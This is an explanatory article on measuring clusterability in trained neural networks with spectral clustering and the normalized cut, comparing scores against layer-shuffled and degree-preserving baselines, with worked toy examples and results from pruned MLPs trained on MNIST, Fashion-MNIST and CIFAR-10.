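# Spectral clustering of neural network weights, compared with shuffled networks

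## Turning a trained network into a graph and dividing it

Spectral clustering of neural network weights is a way to test whether a trained neural network contains separate parts. It treats the network as a graph, with a node for each neuron and an edge for each connection, and divides the nodes into groups so that strong connections fall mostly inside groups and weak ones between them. Researchers score the division with the normalized cut, or n-cut, and compare that score with the scores of shuffled copies of the same network. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on image classifiers in 2020 and 2021, especially those Filan, Casper and colleagues reported in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021).

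People measure how well a network divides into parts because they might be able to understand such a network one part at a time, much as a programmer can read one function of a large program without keeping the rest in mind. Reading a modern network neuron by neuron is infeasible, since the largest have trillions of parameters. Filan's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, connects the hope of understanding networks in this way to the danger of goal misgeneralization. Two networks can behave identically on all their training data and still pursue different goals elsewhere. For example, if the object an agent must reach was always in the same spot during training, the agent may later go to that spot and ignore the object. Its behavior in training wouldn't reveal the problem, so Filan wants to examine the computation inside the network. Clusters in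 the weights are at best a first step. The dissertation requires a module to be structurally separate and to have a distinct function, but the graph method measures only the separation, so a group it finds is a cluster and counts as a module only if it also has a distinct function.

### Neurons, weights and layers

Each neuron in such a network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result, called its activation, is a single number that serves as an input to other neurons. Training adjusts the weights and biases a little at a time until the network's outputs on example data are close to the right answers. After that the weights stay fixed. The further a weight is from zero, whether positive or negative, the more the neuron supplying the input affects the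 one receiving it.

In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer but none in its own. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, introduces MLPs as the simplest deep networks. The main MLPs of Filan and colleagues classify images of 28 × 28 pixels. Each has 784 inputs (one per pixel), four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and ten outputs (one per image class), for a total of 1,818 neurons and just under 400,000 weights.

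A convolutional neural network, or CNN, needs fewer weights because it reuses the same ones at many positions. Each layer turns one stack of two-dimensional grids, called channels, into another. For each pair of incoming and outgoing channels, the layer has a small square of weights, often three by three. It slides this square across the incoming channel, multiplying and adding at each position. The sum of the results over all incoming channels is the outgoing channel. A channel therefore acts like a neuron that responds to the same pattern anywhere in the image.

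### The weight graph

To build the weight graph of an MLP, Filan and colleagues make every neuron a node, including the inputs and outputs. An undirected edge joins two neurons if they are in adjacent layers and the weight between them is not zero. The edge's weight is the absolute value of the network's weight, so connections of 0.8 and −0.8 give edges of the same weight. The edge weights form a symmetric adjacency matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$, or zero if there is no edge.

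The table excludes biases and any neurons that have lost all their connections. Such neurons are common after pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero during training, and they no longer affect the network's output. Keeping them would also cause a division by zero, because the calculation divides by the total weight attached to each neuron.

This is a severe simplification. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a graph of this kind cannot distinguish a positive association between neurons from a negative one, and it is debatable whether the graph should leave out biases or use single neurons as its units. But the graph depends only on the learned weights, so an analyst can build it without any data and without running the network. For comparison, Hod and colleagues built graphs that weight the edge between two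 neurons by the squared rank correlation of their activations over a set of images. Those graphs are denser, because neurons in distant layers can correlate, but they describe the network's behavior on one dataset.

For a CNN, the nodes are channels. Each pair of incoming and outgoing channels is connected by a square of weights, which must be reduced to a single number. Filan and colleagues use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. They also tried the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, and got similar results. They leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers that usually come at the end of a CNN, so the graph covers only the convolutional layers. One of their small CNNs, with three convolutional layers of 64 channels each, becomes a graph of 192 nodes and at most 8,192 edges.

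Many CNNs apply batch normalization between convolutional layers, which divides each channel's values by their typical spread and multiplies them by a learned factor $\gamma$. A large weight is in effect a small one if this step then shrinks its channel tenfold. Filan and colleagues therefore divide the weights by the moving standard deviation $\sigma$ recorded during training and multiply them by $\gamma$. If the entries of a square sum to 2 in absolute value, and the channel has $\sigma = 4$ and $\gamma = 1$, the edge gets a weight of 0.5. Hod and colleagues write the factor as $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. ResNets, a family of CNNs, also have skip connections that carry a layer's output past the layers that follow. When one channel feeds several layers in this way, Hod and colleagues count each of its appearances as a separate neuron.

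### Degree, volume and n-cut

A network small enough to check by hand can illustrate the definitions. It has two rows, each with an input, a hidden neuron and an output, connected in that order by weights of 1. The four connections between the rows have weights of only 0.1, so the rows are almost separate.

The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges, and the volume of a group $X$ of neurons is the sum of their degrees:

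$$d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{vol}(X) = \sum_{i \in X} d_i .$$

Each input and output in the toy network has a degree of 1.1. Each hidden neuron has a degree of 2.2 because it has edges on both sides. One lane has a volume of 1.1 + 2.2 + 1.1 = 4.4, and the whole network has a volume of 8.8.

Write $W(X, \bar X)$ for the total weight of the edges that run between a group $X$ and everything outside it. For a division of the network into $k$ clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$, the normalized cut is

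$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)} .$$

Each term in the n-cut is the share of a cluster's edge weight that connects it to other clusters. No term can exceed 1, so the n-cut ranges from 0, when the clusters have no connection to one another, to $k$. A lower n-cut means a cleaner division, and Filan and colleagues say that a network with a low n-cut has high absolute clusterability.

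Shi and Malik (2000), in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, devised the n-cut to divide pictures into regions. A simpler criterion is to minimize the edge weight cut, without dividing by volume, but this often just separates one node from the rest, as von Luxburg (2007) explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. Suppose the toy network had a third input with a single connection of weight 0.05. Cutting off that input would remove a weight of only 0.05, whereas separating the lanes would remove 0.4, so the simpler criterion would cut off the input. The n-cut for that division is slightly above 1, because all of the input's edge weight is cut, while the n-cut for separating the lanes is still about 0.18.

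Here are four ways to cut the original six-neuron network in two.

| Division | Edge weight severed | Volumes of the two clusters | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 0.4 | 4.4 and 4.4 | 0.18 |
| One input against the rest | 1.1 | 1.1 and 7.7 | 1.14 |
| Both inputs against the rest | 2.2 | 2.2 and 6.6 | 1.33 |
| Hidden layer against inputs and outputs | 4.4 | 4.4 and 4.4 | 2.00 |

The lanes score 2 × 0.4/4.4, or about 0.18. Separating the two inputs from the rest scores 2.2/2.2 + 2.2/6.6, or about 1.33, and would still score 1.33 if the cross weights were 0.5 or 0.01. Neurons in the same layer have no edges between them, so a cluster confined to one layer has no internal edge weight and always contributes 1 to the sum. To get a low n-cut, clusters have to span layers, as the lanes do. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017; journal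 version 2018) handles this property of layered graphs differently, by grouping the neurons within each layer according to how similarly they connect to the adjacent layers.

Some papers multiply the sum by one half. Von Luxburg's definition includes this factor to avoid counting each cut edge twice, although her own derivations are correct only without it. The appendix of Hod and colleagues also includes it. Filan and colleagues leave it out, as did the first version of their work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which mentions the discrepancy in a footnote. With the factor, the two lanes score 0.09. The factor doesn't affect which of two divisions is cleaner or how a network compares with its shuffled copies, but raw scores from different papers can be compared directly only if both include it or both omit it.

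### N-cut as a probability

Raw n-cuts such as 7.1 or 10.3 are hard to picture, but Filan and colleagues relate them to a probability. Suppose every edge is cut in the middle, leaving each of its two neurons with a stub that carries the edge's full weight. We pick one of the $k$ clusters uniformly at random, then pick a stub attached to a neuron in that cluster, with probability proportional to the stub's weight. The n-cut divided by $k$ is the probability that the stub belongs to an edge leading out of the cluster.

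For the two lanes this chance is 0.18/2, or about 9%. An untrained MLP of the kind described above has an n-cut between 10.2 and 10.4 when the algorithm divides it into 12 clusters, so the chance that a connection leads to a different cluster is roughly 86%.

Because the cluster is chosen at random first, a small cluster counts as much as a large one, and the result can differ from the overall share of edge weight that crosses a boundary. For example, when the two inputs of the toy network form one cluster and the other four neurons form the second, half of all the stub weight belongs to cut edges, but the n-cut divided by 2 is two thirds. The small cluster raises the average because all of its edges cross the boundary. The two figures agree when the clusters have equal volumes.

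The random-walk interpretation of the n-cut goes back to Meilă and Shi (2001), *A Random Walks View of Spectral Segmentation*. A walker moves from node to node, choosing each edge with a probability proportional to its weight. For a division into two clusters, the n-cut is the probability that a walker in the first cluster leaves it in one step, plus the corresponding probability for the second. In a good division, the walker stays in the same cluster for a long time. Von Luxburg states the equation for graphs that are not bipartite, whereas the weight graph of an MLP is bipartite because its edges only join odd-numbered layers to even-numbered ones. The equation still holds because it concerns a single step.

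Multiplying all the weights in a network by the same number leaves the n-cut unchanged, as the 2020 version notes, so overall growth or shrinkage of the weights does not by itself explain a drop in n-cut during training. The n-cut does depend heavily on the number of clusters, which the analyst has to choose, so it means little unless that number is reported with it. Filan and colleagues use 12 for their main results. The 2020 version used 4, and Hod and colleagues used 16, or 32 for their largest networks. In the toy network, asking for three clusters forces the algorithm to break up a lane. Cutting one input off its lane raises the n-cut from 0.18 to about 1.48, even though the network is unchanged. Untrained MLPs score between 2.3 and 2.45 with four clusters, which is about 60% on the stub reading, compared with 86% with twelve.

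### Finding a good division

The formula can be used to compare divisions, but trying every division is feasible only for small graphs. Six neurons can be split into two groups in 31 ways, while for 1,818 neurons the number of ways to make even two groups has 547 digits. Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is also NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the graph.

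Spectral clustering replaces this problem with an easier one that uses the graph Laplacian, $L = D - A$, where $D$ has the neurons' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dividing each row of $L$ by the degree of its neuron gives the normalized Laplacian, $L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}L$. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one for each neuron, that the matrix only scales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Filan and colleagues took the following algorithm from Shi and Malik.

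1. Compute the $k$ eigenvectors of $L_{\text{norm}}$ with the smallest eigenvalues.
2. Read off the $k$ numbers that these eigenvectors assign to each neuron, and treat them as the coordinates of a point in $k$-dimensional space.
3. Sort the points into $k$ clusters with k-means. This standard procedure places $k$ centers, assigns every point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.
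4. Put two neurons in the same cluster if their points landed together, and compute the n-cut of the result.

To see why eigenvectors should have anything to do with clusters, give every neuron $i$ some number $f_i$ and consider the quantity

$$f^{\top} L f = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2 .$$

This quantity is small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. If the network consisted of $k$ pieces with no connections between them, giving each piece its own number would make the quantity zero. von Luxburg shows that the eigenvalue 0 then occurs exactly $k$ times, with eigenvectors that are constant on each piece. All neurons in a piece land on the same point, so they are already grouped before k-means runs. If the pieces are weakly linked instead, the $k$ smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and the neurons in each piece land close together.

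The link to n-cut is exact for two clusters. Let $X$ be one cluster and $\bar X$ the other. Give each neuron in $X$ the number $\sqrt{\mathrm{vol}(\bar X)/\mathrm{vol}(X)}$, and each neuron in $\bar X$ the number $-\sqrt{\mathrm{vol}(X)/\mathrm{vol}(\bar X)}$. With these values, a little algebra gives

$$\frac{f^{\top} L f}{f^{\top} D f} = \text{n-cut}(X, \bar X).$$

The best division thus minimizes this ratio, on condition that $f$ takes only two values of the prescribed kind. That condition makes the problem hard, so spectral clustering drops it and lets $f$ take any real values whose average, weighted by each neuron's degree, is zero. Without the zero-average requirement, a constant $f$ would minimize the ratio but give no information about how to divide the network. The solution to this relaxed problem is the eigenvector of $L_{\text{norm}}$ with the second smallest eigenvalue, which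 a computer can find quickly. The argument for more than two clusters is similar but uses $k$ eigenvectors, and k-means converts their continuous values into a definite division.

For the toy network, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1, 1, 1.82 and 2. The eigenvector for 0 has the same value everywhere, and the one for 0.18 is 1 throughout one lane and −1 throughout the other. This places the three neurons of each lane at the same point, so k-means returns the lanes as the two clusters. Dropping a condition can only lower the minimum, so no division into two clusters can have an n-cut below the second eigenvalue. The n-cut of the lanes equals that eigenvalue, 0.18, so none of the other 30 divisions has a lower one.

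There is no such certainty for real networks. The best continuous solution usually lies between the permitted values, and rounding it may produce a poor division. Von Luxburg says that the quality of the result is not guaranteed. Her example uses a close relative of the algorithm, which measures clusters by their number of nodes instead of their volume, on a graph shaped like a ladder with some rungs missing. Cutting across the ladder would sever two edges and leave equal halves. The related algorithm instead cuts it lengthwise, through all the remaining rungs, and the result gets worse as the ladder gets longer. We can't expect a fast method to always come within a fixed factor of the best balanced cut either, because that problem can also be NP-hard. Von Luxburg says the spectral approach is popular mainly because it leads to a standard linear algebra problem that is simple to solve.

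Filan and colleagues define the n-cut of a network as the n-cut of whatever division the algorithm returns. Their figures are therefore upper limits on the lowest possible n-cut, since the algorithm may miss a cleaner division. The result can also vary from run to run because k-means starts from randomly placed centers. The software they used makes ten such starts by default. The clustering was less stable for the large networks trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labeled photographs, so they raised the number to 100.

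## Comparing the score with shuffled networks

Uneven weights can lower the n-cut even when they are arranged at random, so a low n-cut alone does not show that training sorted a network into groups. The toy network has four weights of 1 and four of 0.1. If all eight were 0.55, their average, the best division into two clusters would have an n-cut of 1.0. When the actual weights are shuffled within each layer, the best division has an n-cut of about 0.52 on average, because it can cut mostly weak connections.

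The same happens in real networks. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and shuffled the weights within each layer. The shuffled copies had an average n-cut of 10.17 before pruning and 9.18 after pruning set 90% of the weights to zero. Shuffling removes the learned arrangement, so this difference comes entirely from the weight values in each layer.

Chance also improves the score, because the algorithm searches an enormous number of divisions for a good one. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral studied graphs in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked. They measured modularity, the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance. In a random graph of 200 nodes with about four links each, an arbitrary group of 29 nodes has about 8 internal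 links. But the graph can typically be divided into seven groups with about 36 internal links each, which puts more than 60% of all links inside groups. They concluded that a network's modularity must always be compared with that of a random graph.

Their warning also applies to the n-cut. When $k$ clusters have equal volumes, modularity equals $1 - (\text{n-cut}+1)/k$, so the two measures rank such divisions identically. A random division into 12 clusters of equal volume has an n-cut of about 11. Untrained MLPs score between 10.2 and 10.4, so the algorithm finds slightly better divisions than random ones even in networks with no cluster structure.

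### Random initialization and the layer shuffle

One baseline is a set of freshly initialized networks, whose weights are still random. Filan and colleagues computed the n-cuts of 100 such networks for each of three architectures. Their small CNNs scored between 10.90 and 10.95, and a version of VGG-16, a deeper CNN, scored between 8.45 and 8.63. These ranges differ so much that a trained network can be compared only with untrained networks of the same architecture. If it scores below their range, its absolute clusterability has risen during training, but training may only have made the weights more uneven, without arranging them into groups.

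The layer shuffle controls for this by randomly permuting all the entries, including the zeros, within each layer's weight matrix in the trained network. The analyst computes the shuffled network's n-cut in the same way as the original's, then repeats this with new permutations. Filan and colleagues usually made 50 shuffled copies of each network, and *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* used 320. The further the trained network's n-cut lies below those of its copies, the higher its relative clusterability. The algorithm finds new clusters in every copy, so chance groupings lower the copies' n-cuts as much as the original's.

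Before training, the two baselines are practically the same, since shuffling a layer of independent random weights gives another such layer. They separate as training changes the weights. The MNIST networks trained without pruning or any other regularization had an average n-cut of 10.02, compared with 10.17 for their shuffled copies and about 10.3 for untrained networks. The mix of weights in each layer therefore explains only about half of the fall since initialization.

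For CNNs, Filan and colleagues shuffle the edges of the finished graph, which moves each 3×3 square of weights intact to a different pair of channels. Shuffling the individual weights would have made a poor baseline, because each edge would then be the sum of nine unrelated values, and such sums are much more alike than the original edges. The shuffled copies would therefore have high n-cuts, and almost any trained CNN would look clusterable by comparison. The edges already include the batch normalization factors, so the shuffle also scatters the effect of a channel with an unusually large factor.

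### All 36 shuffles of the toy network

The toy network is small enough to check every shuffle. Each layer has two strong weights and two weak ones, which can be arranged in six ways, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 equally likely networks, including the original.

| Position of the four strong connections | Number of shuffles | Lowest n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 4 | 0.18 |
| Both inputs joined to one hidden neuron, both outputs to the other | 2 | 0.18 |
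| Two separate groups, one with three strong connections and one with a single one | 8 | 0.23 |
| One chain, with or without branches, through five neurons | 16 | 0.62 |
| A ring of four neurons, or a star around one hidden neuron | 6 | 1.00 or 1.04 |

Six shuffled networks have the same n-cut as the original, and none has a lower one. Four of the six have the same two lanes, apart from the order of the neurons. The other two are split by depth, with the inputs and one hidden neuron in one cluster and the outputs and the other hidden neuron in the second, so every path from an input to an output includes a weak connection. These two networks have the same n-cut as the lanes even though they do not have two parallel parts. A low n-cut shows that a network divides cleanly, but the analyst has to look at the clusters to learn how.

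The toy network's lanes are almost separate, but it would fail a significance test because one shuffle in six scores as low as it does. Such matches quickly become rarer as the network grows. With four neurons in each of the three layers, and two lanes that each take half of every layer, only about one shuffle in 1.5 million would reproduce the lanes.

### P-values and Z-scores

To test a real network, Filan and colleagues estimate a one-sided p-value. If $r$ of the $n$ shuffled copies have an n-cut at or below that of the trained network, then

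$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}.$$

The extra 1 in the formula counts the trained network itself. If its weights were arranged at random, it would be just one more shuffle, equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), the simpler fraction $r/n$ understates the p-value by about $1/n$ and can be zero, which is impossible for a true permutation p-value because the original arrangement is one of the permutations. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the extra 1 is exact if the random permutations all give different arrangements and none gives back the original. In a layer with thousands of different weights, a repeat is practically impossible.

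With this formula, the lowest possible p-value for 50 shuffles is 1/51, or about 0.02. It is about 0.01 for 100 shuffles and about 0.003 for 320. A network gets the lowest p-value whenever its n-cut is lower than that of every shuffled copy, no matter how large the gap is. Using more shuffles lowers the minimum p-value but does not widen the gap.

Repeated training runs add evidence. If the weights of five independently trained networks were arranged at random, the chance that every network would have a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies is about three in a billion. This happened with the unpruned MNIST networks above, although their n-cut was only 1.4% lower than that of the copies. The stub probability, which is the chance that a connection picked from a random cluster leads out of it, was 83.5% in the trained networks and 84.7% in the copies. The weights are almost certainly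 not arranged at random, but these networks are hardly divided into parts.

The Z-score has no floor. It is the difference between the network's n-cut and the mean of the copies, divided by the copies' standard deviation. But it depends as much on how similar the copies are to one another as on how far the network lies from them. Two of the ImageNet models that Filan and colleagues tested show how misleading this can be:

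| Network | N-cut | Shuffled copies (mean ± standard deviation) | Gap | Standard deviations below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 7% | about 2 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 ± 0.001 | 0.9% | about 57 |

Both networks have a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 shuffles. ResNet-34 has a much more extreme Z-score, but its relative gap from the shuffled average is only about an eighth as large. The two measures also differ for the toy network, whose n-cut is 65% below the average of its 36 shuffles but only 1.2 standard deviations below it. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* cautions that the n-cuts may not follow a normal distribution, in which case a large Z-score can't be converted into a probability in the usual way.

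The problem can even reverse a trend. In *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026) built fixed networks from the brain wiring of 524 infants, trained only an output layer on top, and compared the networks' performance with that of rewired copies. With one method of rewiring, the Z-scores fell slightly with gestational age at birth (a correlation of −0.14). With another, the correlation was +0.04, because the spread among the rewired copies also varied with gestational age and distorted the Z-scores. When they used the raw difference in error instead, the correlations were −0.14 and −0.12. For clusterability, too, the gap in n-cut is a better guide to the size of an effect than either statistic.

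A high p-value, for its part, does not show that a network has no groups. Radicchi, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks*, studied random networks with two built-in communities of equal size. Suppose each node has on average $k_{\text{in}}$ links within its community and $k_{\text{out}}$ links to the other. If all weights are equal, an algorithm can do better than guessing only if

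$$k_{\text{in}} - k_{\text{out}} > \sqrt{k_{\text{in}} + k_{\text{out}}}.$$

With 16 links per node, a split of 11 to 5 is detectable, but a split of 9 to 7 is not, even though the communities exist. Detection is harder when the weights vary a lot independently of the communities. If the weights follow an exponential distribution, the required difference grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and 11 to 5 is barely detectable. The derivation uses spectral optimization of modularity on graphs without layers, so the exact thresholds do not apply to an MLP. But a trained network could also contain groups too weak to make it score better than its shuffles.

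### What a layer shuffle keeps and destroys

The layer shuffle keeps each layer's set of weights, and therefore its sparsity and total weight. Connections still run only between neighboring layers. These properties can't explain a difference in score between the trained network and its shuffled copies, because both share them.

Shuffling changes almost everything else, including the total strength of each neuron. In MNIST, for example, the edge pixels are black in nearly every image. An input of zero gives its weights no gradient, so training changes the weights of the central pixels but leaves those of the edge pixels close to their starting values. The input neurons can therefore end up with very different strengths. In a shuffled copy, each input neuron has a random sample of the layer's weights, so their strengths are nearly equal. Shuffling a pruned network can also increase the number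 of neurons in its graph, because neurons without any connections are dropped from the trained network's graph but shuffling reconnects them. If 90% of a layer's weights are zero, the chance that a neuron with 256 possible outgoing weights receives only zeros is about two in a trillion.

The shuffle also breaks the match between a neuron's incoming and outgoing strength. In the toy network, each hidden neuron has an incoming and outgoing strength of 1.1. In the two shuffles that are split by depth, one hidden neuron has 2 coming in and 0.2 going out, and the other has the reverse. This mismatch produces their low n-cut.

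Such a mismatch need not affect what a network computes. Suppose the toy network uses rectified linear units, which pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero. We can multiply the incoming weights and the bias of one hidden neuron by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, then do the opposite for the other hidden neuron. Every output stays the same, but the n-cut falls from 0.18 to 0.02, and the best division now separates the inputs from the outputs instead of separating the lanes.

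Randomly shuffling the weights of a large matrix almost always destroys low-rank structure too, whether or not that structure reflects groups of neurons. A weight matrix has low rank if all its rows are mixtures of a few patterns. Some low-rank layers consist of groups, such as a layer made of two uniform blocks, but others don't. For example, if every weight is the product of one number for the sending neuron and one for the receiving neuron, the matrix has rank one and contains no information beyond the strengths of the neurons.

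Any of these properties could give a trained network a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies. Bertamini and colleagues point out that a comparison with randomized networks tests only what the randomization changes. Rewiring a brain network usually changes both which regions are connected and which connections have the large weights. In 200 adult brain networks, they found that the placement of the weights accounted for between 28% and 75% of the advantage that earlier work had attributed to the wiring, depending on the rewiring method. Comparing a trained network with a layer shuffle similarly combines the effect of groups with the effect of neuron strengths. The topology-preserving shuffle, which moves only the non-zero weights, keeps each neuron's number of connections but still scrambles the neuron strengths.

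### Baselines that keep degrees and strengths

Network scientists commonly use stricter baselines. In *Specificity and stability in topology of protein networks*, Maslov and Sneppen randomized the network of protein interactions in yeast while keeping each protein's number of links the same. Their procedure repeatedly picks two links, say from A to B and from C to D, and replaces them with links from A to D and from C to B. If either new link already exists, it picks another pair instead. The real network had 20 links among its 15 most connected proteins, compared with about 56 in the randomized copies. Because each protein had the same number of links in the copies, the number of links per protein can't explain this difference.

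The configuration model uses the same idea. It is a random network in which every node keeps its original degree, or its original strength if the edges have weights. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021) describes it as a comparison with all possible networks that have the same degrees. The formula for modularity includes this comparison, but the formula for the n-cut does not. Researchers can also test a modularity score afterwards, as *Comparison and validation of community structures in complex networks* did with 100 degree-preserving rewirings of each network. The rewired copies had much lower modularity, so the degrees alone did not explain the communities.

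A shuffled network that keeps each node's degree can still be a poor baseline. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) calls the configuration model too lenient for brains, because its random networks have many more long-distance connections than real brains do. An unrestricted version for an MLP would have a similar flaw, since it would connect neurons within the same layer or in non-adjacent layers. The layer shuffle avoids that error but does not preserve each neuron's strength, the total weight of its connections.

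Link swapping would not help with an unpruned MLP because its layers are already fully connected, so the procedure rejects every swap. The baseline would instead have to move the weights while preserving the strengths. *Constrained Randomisation of Weighted Networks* (2012) offers a procedure for this case, where all possible edges exist. For networks with missing edges, *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks* (2011) introduced a method that preserves the degrees and the set of weights exactly and the strengths approximately.

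Milisav, Bazinet and colleagues improved on it in *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks* (2024). Their algorithm first swaps links as Maslov and Sneppen did, then exchanges pairs of weights whenever this brings the strengths of the nodes closer to their original values. It also accepts some exchanges that make the match worse, to avoid getting stuck. In four brain networks, the strengths in the copies had an average rank correlation of at least 0.996 with the originals. Link swapping alone didn't preserve the strongest nodes. In one of the networks, only 0.03% of 10,000 copies still had a heavy-tailed distribution of strengths. The choice of baseline also changed some of the conclusions about how the brain networks were organized. To adapt the algorithm to an MLP, one would exchange weights only within a layer and match each neuron's incoming and outgoing strengths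 separately.

Studies of small connection patterns in trained networks show why degrees matter. In *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2024) trained 350 networks on a model of insect flight, pruned them, and counted patterns such as two connections that meet at one neuron. They compared these counts with those in random networks that had the same number of neurons and connections in each layer. In the networks with 98% of their weights removed, every pattern was far more or far less common than in the random networks, with average Z-scores well above 10 or well below −10.

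For the simplest patterns, though, the degrees determine the count completely. A neuron with $n$ incoming or $n$ outgoing connections has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of them, so a baseline that kept each neuron's degrees would have reproduced the count exactly. The same holds for chains of two connections, which can be counted by multiplying each neuron's number of incoming connections by its number of outgoing ones and adding the results. Zahn and colleagues found far fewer chains than in the random networks, which suggests that neurons with many incoming connections tended to have few outgoing ones. The same kind of mismatch gives the depth-split toy networks their low n-cut.

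*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks wired like a brain seemed to have an advantage over simple random networks, but the advantage disappeared when the random networks had the same degrees. Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, came closer to such a baseline for ordinary trained MLPs. They compared pattern counts in a small MLP with counts in randomized copies based on the network's "local properties", but did not compute n-cuts. Filan and colleagues do not report a baseline that preserves each neuron's strength, so their comparisons cannot separate the effect of groups from that of uneven neuron strengths.

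## Pruned multilayer perceptrons

Filan and colleagues began with MLPs that had 90% of their weights pruned, which they compared with shuffled copies. Their reason for pruning came from biology. Brains and many other biological networks divide into parts, possibly because connections use resources and evolution favors networks that need few of them. If limiting connections tends to produce separate parts, an artificial network should also divide more cleanly after pruning.

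### Why saving connections might produce groups

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested this idea by evolving small neural networks in simulation. Each network received an eight-pixel image and had to detect whether the left and right halves both contained an object, meaning a pattern from a fixed list. The task divides into parts, because a network can evaluate each half separately and then combine the answers. In 50 runs, only accuracy affected which networks reproduced. In 50 others, selection also favored networks with fewer or shorter connections, measured by default as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections.

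After 25,000 generations, the networks evolved with a connection cost had a modularity of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for networks evolved for accuracy alone. In 56% of the runs with a cost, and none of the runs without one, the most modular split put the left and right inputs in different groups. The median network evolved with a cost classified all 256 possible images correctly, while the median network evolved without one got 98% right. When the task changed to reporting an object in either half, the networks with a cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for those without.

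The neurons of an MLP have no positions, so its connections have no lengths. But Clune and colleagues got similar results when they penalized the number of connections instead of their length, and pruning reduces that number.

In their simulations, a connection cost raised modularity even on a task without separate parts, although by less than on the divisible task. Randomly generated networks also tended to be more modular when their conn, connection costs were lower. A 2016 follow-up, *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, generated 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections and found the same tendency. Some modularity therefore comes from having few connections, whatever the network computes. The layer shuffle controls for this because it keeps the network equally sparse.

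Pruning shapes a network more crudely than evolution does. Evolutionary selection compares whole networks and can favor one whose few connections are well placed. Pruning removes the smallest weights until it reaches a quota, and training can then adjust only the weights that remain. A sparse network also doesn't necessarily divide cleanly. Expander graphs, for example, have few edges per node, but dividing one into large pieces always cuts many edges.

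### The experiments of 2020

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, the 2020 version of the work, used MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. As Filan describes the procedure, each network trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then for 20 more with pruning. Every ten training steps, the smallest weights became zero. If $t$ runs from 0 at the start of pruning to 1 at the end, the share of weights at zero is

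$$s(t) = 0.9 - 0.4\,(1-t)^3 .$$

The share of weights removed starts at 50%, reaches 85% halfway through pruning and then rises slowly to 90%, so the network has time to adapt to the last removals. An MLP for MNIST keeps about 40,000 of its 400,000 weights, or an average of 44 connections per neuron. It still classifies 98.4% of the test images correctly.

The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset, divided each network into four clusters and compared it with 320 layer-shuffled copies. Without dropout, seven of the ten MNIST networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffled copies. So did all ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of clothing. These results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences are small. The average n-cut was 2.00 for the MNIST networks and 2.04 for their copies, and 1.88 for the Fashion-MNIST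 networks and 1.99 for their copies.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs of animals and vehicles, by contrast, only one of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies, and five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs. If the weights were arranged randomly, the probability of five or more networks having a higher n-cut than all their copies would be less than one in ten billion. Training on CIFAR-10 evidently arranged the weights non-randomly, but in half of the networks this made them harder to divide cleanly.

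Uneven neuron strengths could have this effect, although this is a conjecture. A neuron with strong connections to many others is hard to place in a cluster, since most of its connections lead out of whichever cluster it joins. A layer shuffle spreads those connections over many neurons, and the algorithm can place each of them where it fits best. The shuffled copies would then have lower n-cuts than the trained network. A mismatch between incoming and outgoing strength has the opposite effect, as in the toy network, so ignoring neuron strengths can bias the comparison in either direction.

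The 2021 version used CIFAR-10 only for a CNN, so it did not follow up on this result for MLPs.

### Twelve clusters and 50 shuffles

For the 2021 version, Filan and colleagues trained five networks per condition, used 12 clusters and 50 shuffles, and also measured each network just before pruning began. The table shows the averages for networks trained on MNIST without dropout or weight penalties, and the stub probability for each n-cut.

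| MNIST networks | N-cut | Chance that a connection leaves its cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.2 to 10.4 | 85% to 87% |
| Trained, before pruning | 10.02 | 83.5% |
| Shuffled copies of these | 10.17 | 84.7% |
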